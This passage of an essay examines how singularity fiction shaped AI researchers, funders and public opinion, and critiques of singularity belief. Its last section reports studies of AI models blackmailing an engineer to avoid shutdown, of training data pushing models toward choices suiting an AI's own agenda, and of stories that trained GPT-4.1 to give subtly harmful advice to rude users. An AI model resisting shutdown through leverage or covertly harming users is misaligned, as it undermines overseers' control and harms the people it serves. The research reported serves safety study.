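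"Singularity" also became a label for real work. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. The word "singularity" has probably affected people's thinking more than "worm" has. People can talk about computer worms without believing in Brunner's version, but a listener who hears "singularity" may think of an intelligence explosion when the speaker means only fast progress.

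### What AI researchers read

Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about what they read for pleasure. Their paper, *What AI researchers read*, combines the interviews with existing evidence and identifies six areas in which literature plays a role. The table gives examples from Dillon's short account of the study, *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (2022).

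| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Research focus | William Gibson's *Neuromancer* made a team working on network technology think about "a cooler interface" |
| Career choice | Isaac Asimov's robot stories made one researcher want to become an expert in cognitive robotics |
| Community | A major British AI centre named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks |
| Communication | Researchers use *The Terminator* as an example, or explain why it misrepresents their work |
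| Ethical thinking | One researcher thought about minds through Andrei Tarkovsky's films, and another named *Madame Bovary* |
| Possible societies | Researchers mentioned Banks's Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy |

Little of this concerns runaway change. The Culture novels include machines far cleverer than people, but the researchers discussed the novels as models of a future society. Dillon describes Vinge's "True Names" as an influence on people working in virtual reality. Engineers in the 1980s could try to build the novella's network, which users could walk around in, but not its forgotten program that grows by itself.

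Dillon says that direct influence, where somebody reads about an invention and builds it, is very rare, and that the famous examples are often wrong. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though people commonly credit his fiction. One of his novels did inspire the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to spend six months with scientists at a national laboratory designing a pulley to haul things into space, but it didn't work.

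The study was a pilot, and twenty interviews can show that a kind of influence exists but not how common it is. If one AI researcher in ten had chosen the field because of a novel about superintelligence, a random sample of twenty would have a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of including none of them. The sample was also entirely British, and the interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to say about themselves. This is a particular problem for career choice, because a child who already likes robots is more likely to pick up Asimov.

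The communal areas named after writers are a minor example, but they show an influence that doesn't depend on childhood reading. One researcher took the names as a sign that she ought to read Asimov and Banks. Dillon points out that shared reading can exclude people as well as bring them together, especially if most of the books are by white British and American men.

### Founders, believers and the Torment Nexus

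People who fund AI research also talk about the science fiction they read. According to Nautilus, Jeff Bezos cites Banks's Culture novels, Sergey Brin of Google has cited Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*, and Elon Musk named three of SpaceX's landing drones after Banks's starships. We should be careful about inferring influence from such lists, because reporters ask billionaires which novels shaped them but rarely ask people who loved the same novels as teenagers and went into unrelated work.

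Stross thinks the influence is real and regrets it. In a 2023 talk called "We're Sorry We Created the Torment Nexus", he argued that rich men have mistaken the entertainment of their youth for plans. The title comes from a joke by the writer Alex Blechman about a company that proudly builds the Torment Nexus from a novel called *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. Readers can admire the machine in a cautionary tale and ignore the warning. Banks's novels don't fit this pattern well, because their machines are mostly benevolent and readers can want them without misreading the books.

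Yudkowsky is a better example of the influence of singularity fiction in particular. He has said that he found his life's work as a teenager when he read Vinge. But the passage he quotes comes from Vinge's note on "Bookworm, Run!" in a collection of stories, so Vinge's argument may have persuaded him rather than the story. Stories have evidently persuaded some people too. In a LessWrong discussion, *the unreasonable effectiveness of fiction*, a reader tells a novelist that his Crystal trilogy was the main reason they became concerned about AI safety. It helped them grasp the difference between a faster mind and a better one, and led them to Nick Bostrom's philosophical work, which presumably also helped persuade them.

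### Fiction and public opinion

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns about dangerous technologies. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, the institute's Emilia Javorsky recalls that when it began talking about the risks of AI, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". Those references show what editors thought readers would recognise, but not what readers believed.

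Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, separate what people can imagine from what they expect. They interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT appeared and half in 2024 and 2025. None studied science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The researchers asked the students to describe a very good and a very bad future with AI, however unlikely, and separately to say what they thought would happen.

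The students found it easy to describe bad futures, such as wars against robots and machine dictatorships. About a third sometimes just named a film and assumed the interviewer knew the rest. One said, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vague, with better hospitals, better schools and more security, and they could think of few stories to help them. They thought milder versions of the problems in the films could be real, but didn't usually treat the films as forecasts.

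Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap and worry about its effect on politics, because people can hardly campaign for a future they can't picture. The worry is reasonable, but the interviews didn't test it and can't show that films caused the gap, since disasters may be easier to describe than contentment. The students had absorbed one kind of story and could picture an army of robots, but no famous film that a student could name depicts a change like Economics 2.0, in which nobody attacks and people just stop mattering.

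There is some evidence about uploading, which is closer to the singularity. In an online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, people who watched more science fiction were more likely to support developing the technology. After allowing for age, politics, religion and other differences, support was 0.27 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4 for each of the three steps from rarely watching to watching nearly every day, or about 0.8 points in all. Frequent viewing had no direct link with believing that uploading was likely, although people who felt immersed in what they watched thought it somewhat more likely. But we can't tell from a survey whether the programmes made uploading attractive or whether people who already liked the idea chose to watch them.

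An experiment can test whether a story affects its readers, because the researchers decide who reads it. In 2015, the psychologists Martina Mara and Markus Appel published a field experiment in which 75 people met a humanlike robot. Beforehand, some read a short science fiction story, some a factual leaflet and some nothing. Those who had read the story found the robot less eerie than the other two groups did. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues argue more generally that science fiction gives meaning to new technologies that would otherwise be disconcerting.

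This result goes against the common assumption that science fiction makes people afraid of machines, but we can learn very little from it about singularity stories. The participants reacted to a single robot in front of them, minutes after reading. A belief that machines will soon advance beyond human understanding is more abstract and presumably takes longer to form. To test whether fiction encourages that belief, researchers would have to give one group *Accelerando* and another a novel of similar length, then ask both for their forecasts some months later. They would also have to account for dropouts, since many people might not finish *Accelerando*.

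### The Rapture for nerds

The best-known insult to believers in the singularity, "the Rapture for nerds", is also usually credited to a science fiction novel, *The Cassini Division* (1998) by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod. Many evangelical Christians believe that in the Rapture, God will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else to face a time of catastrophe.

MacLeod's novel is set in the twenty-fourth century. Uploaded people once ran their minds at enormous speed and took apart one of Jupiter's moons, and their posthuman descendants now live on the planet. They broadcast viruses that ruin electronic computers, so the socialist society in the rest of the solar system relies on mechanical ones. Ellen May Ngwethu belongs to the force that guards against the posthumans and wants to bombard Jupiter with comets. She maintains that uploads only imitate people, so destroying them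 would not be murder, but others in the book think it would be genocide.

In *The Cassini Division*, something very like a singularity has happened, and Ellen has to deal with the results. MacLeod's phrase ridicules the people who expected it to save them, not their predictions about the machines, though people often quote it to suggest that no singularity will happen.

Belief in the singularity resembles religion. Uploading offers life after death, a superintelligence has many of the powers of a god, and the singularity is always fairly near. In his comments on LessWrong, Stross calls the whole movement an attempt by "self-avowed rationalists" to recreate the Christian patterns of their upbringing without God or Jesus. He adds that he was raised Jewish and wants none of it. A reader asked him what a sensible way to think about the future and prepare for it would look like, if it were not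 to seem religious to him. Stross didn't answer the question. He replied that he was something of a sceptic and described the space opera he is writing, which has holy wars but no singularity, and in which these beliefs turn out to be a successful design for evangelical religions among technological civilisations.

Stross calls the movement TESCREAL, an acronym discussed in a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements that mostly hope to improve or replace humanity through technology, or to protect its distant future. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, which also promised a better kind of human, and argue that the movements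 inspired the present race to build AGI. In their view, the promise of utopia lets companies excuse the harm they do now, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power.

Their paper also contains an engineering argument. Engineers normally test a product against a stated purpose, but nobody can state everything a general intelligence is for, so nobody can test it properly. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building systems with well-defined tasks. This argument doesn't depend on the ideology of the people building AGI, so readers who dislike their account of the seven movements' history can still accept it.

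People accused of treating the singularity as a religion usually reply that a belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. In cosmology, for example, Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed in 1931 that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom". Fred Hoyle, the astronomer who wrote *The Black Cloud*, disliked theories of this kind partly because they reminded him of religious creation. Despite the resemblance, most cosmologists accepted the theory after 1965, when astronomers detected radiation left over from the early universe.

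The reply has a limit, because if someone longs for immortality and would expect a singularity whatever the evidence, their confidence isn't evidence that one will happen. Stross's remark is a fair reason to discount believers' confidence, but not to ignore their arguments. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research also don't depend on what the person reading them hopes for.

The comparison also fits some people much better than others. Kurzweil hopes to live forever, as believers in the Rapture do, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone, including those who saw it coming. Critics sometimes add that believers in the singularity keep moving the date, as the followers of the American preacher William Miller did when Christ failed to return by the spring of 1844. But weather forecasters change their forecasts too, and it matters more whether a forecaster has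 said in advance what would count as a mistake, as *AI 2027* did for at least part of its story.

### Who decides how fast it goes?

Other critics object to the politics of these stories. In his 2009 essay "The Singularity Is Here", the critic Steven Shaviro complains that enthusiasts such as Kurzweil describe technology as if it grew independently of economic conflict and anyone's decisions. He reads *Accelerando* as a story about capitalism, and suggests that the inhuman intelligence people are waiting for already exists as capital and finance. Shalizi makes a similar argument about markets and bureaucracies, but Shaviro is more interested in who benefits.

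Computer chips illustrate his point. Singularity writers often treat the steady doubling of chip performance almost as a law of nature. But from the 1990s, semiconductor companies published shared roadmaps with targets for each new generation, and spent enormous sums to meet them. Progress was steady partly because the companies had agreed on what to aim for, and stories that take the doubling as their starting point leave out that coordination.

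*Accelerando* is open to this criticism, because nobody in it decides to create Economics 2.0. Stross could answer that competition can make the pace feel beyond the control of the companies involved, since one that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't. But a government, or all the companies together, may still be able to choose the pace, and Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down makes sense only if somebody can.

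The journalist and novelist Annalee Newitz makes a different complaint in an essay that Boing Boing's *The Singularity won't be heaven* quotes at length. Newitz thinks visions of the singularity aren't weird enough, because they imagine technology solving our present problems but not creating new ones. Many early reformers believed that industry would free the poor from physical labour. When Friedrich Engels walked through Manchester in the mid-nineteenth century, the pollution and misery around the factories took him by surprise. Even penicillin did damage that doctors are now trying to undo.

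Newitz called the essay "Why the Singularity isn't going to happen", but these examples support the weaker conclusion that a singularity might not be a paradise. Industrialisation transformed the planet so much that Newitz says it is only a slight exaggeration to call it a different planet from the one of 1750. If AI did the same, the result might be a singularity.

Cory Doctorow, who wrote the Boing Boing post, agrees with Newitz that forecasters tend to assume a technology will go far enough to help them and then stop. The record industry, for example, foresaw that people would put a disc player in every room and buy their music again on CD, but not that they would copy the discs and share them online. But Doctorow thinks the criticism doesn't apply to the singularity novels, which are largely about problems hidden inside solutions. He names Vinge's *Rainbows End*, Rudy Rucker's *Postsingular*,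 Karl Schroeder's *Sun of Suns* and the stories he was writing with Stross. In fiction, he says, the singularity is a straw man for attacking the idea that technology cures everything.

*Rainbows End* supports him. Its main character, Robert Gu, is a great poet whom new medicine cures of Alzheimer's disease. He regains his mind and much of his youth but can no longer write poetry. Vinge had clearly thought about what a patient might lose by being cured.

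Doctorow's reply works less well against Shaviro, because a novel can describe a technology's terrible side effects and still treat it as a force of nature. Some novelists avoid this better than others. In *Blood Music*, readers know who injected the cells. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the researchers who wake the Blight are greedy for what is in the archive. But these are one-time decisions by a few people, and fiction has had more trouble with decisions that a thousand companies make every quarter.

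### When AI reads the stories

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, including singularity stories about dangerous AI and discussions of them. A model trained to predict this text might learn how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way.

In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) suggests that Anthropic's model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned before its safety training, and that its expectations about AI "most likely" came from science fiction. The Next Web presented this suggestion as a finding in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). But the researchers did not train a model without science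 fiction to see whether the blackmail stopped. Their model misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which fits their explanation but does not show that science fiction caused the blackmail.

They also tried the opposite, training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants it to follow and stories about AIs that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In other experiments, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories mattered. They wrote many of them to show a character with good mental health, but concede that any stories about kind, ethical AI might have worked.

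*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the best controlled study of the original worry. The researchers trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models differed mainly in their training text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile artificial minds, about 9% of the collection. The other two were trained on the ordinary text with about 1% artificial documents added, which showed AI misbehaving in one model's training text and behaving well in the other's.

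The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of which would suit an AI with its own agenda. They drew the situations from writing about AI safety. One is based on the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The artificial documents covered the situations taken from articles but not those taken from textbooks, so the textbook situations test whether the models applied what they had learned to cases the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the action that would suit an AI with its own agenda.

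| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI from the training data made the models choose better, so that text does affect their answers. Adding documents about misbehaving AI had a much smaller effect, and none on the textbook questions. There were only two options, so random choice would score 50%. The 51% could therefore mean that this model was choosing at random, rather than that it had learned to prefer the worse option.

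Surprisingly, after all four models had the same further training to be helpful and safe, the model first trained on extra text about misbehaving AI chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may more easily correct behaviour that a model already recognises. The harm did last in other versions of the experiment, where the bad examples came near the end of the first stage of training. The benefit of the good examples also lasted. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

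These results don't isolate the effect of fiction, because the documents that the researchers removed included news and research as well as stories, and the artificial ones ranged from lecture transcripts to film summaries. We therefore can't tell whether fiction like Vinge's did more damage than safety research on the same subject. In a separate test, Tice and colleagues used only stories. They added a friendly AI to more than 5,000 out-of-copyright works, giving Huckleberry Finn, for instance, a loyal artificial companion. These stories helped far less than the documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers' explanation is that most of the words in fiction describe plot and scenery, but the dilemma documents also resembled the test much more closely. The models were small and only chose between written answers instead of acting.

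*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports experiments that used only stories whose characters were all human. Researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the person asking for help becomes rude, and the helper, still sounding friendly, begins to give subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in less than 1% of conversations with rude users.

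The stories in *Story Imprinting* had hardly any plot, and the researchers say they don't resemble ordinary fiction. The experiment most relevant to novels tested which characters a model copies. The researchers had helpful characters talk about bees when told not to do something, and had dismissive characters talk about crows. The trained model mostly talked about bees. It copied more from characters who were already like an AI assistant, and a version instructed to be dismissive copied more from the dismissive characters.

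Nobody has tested whether the same is true of whole novels. If it is, the Blight may be fairly harmless for a model to read about, because it is nothing like a helpful assistant. Aineko would be a worse influence, because it seems friendly and useful for most of *Accelerando*.
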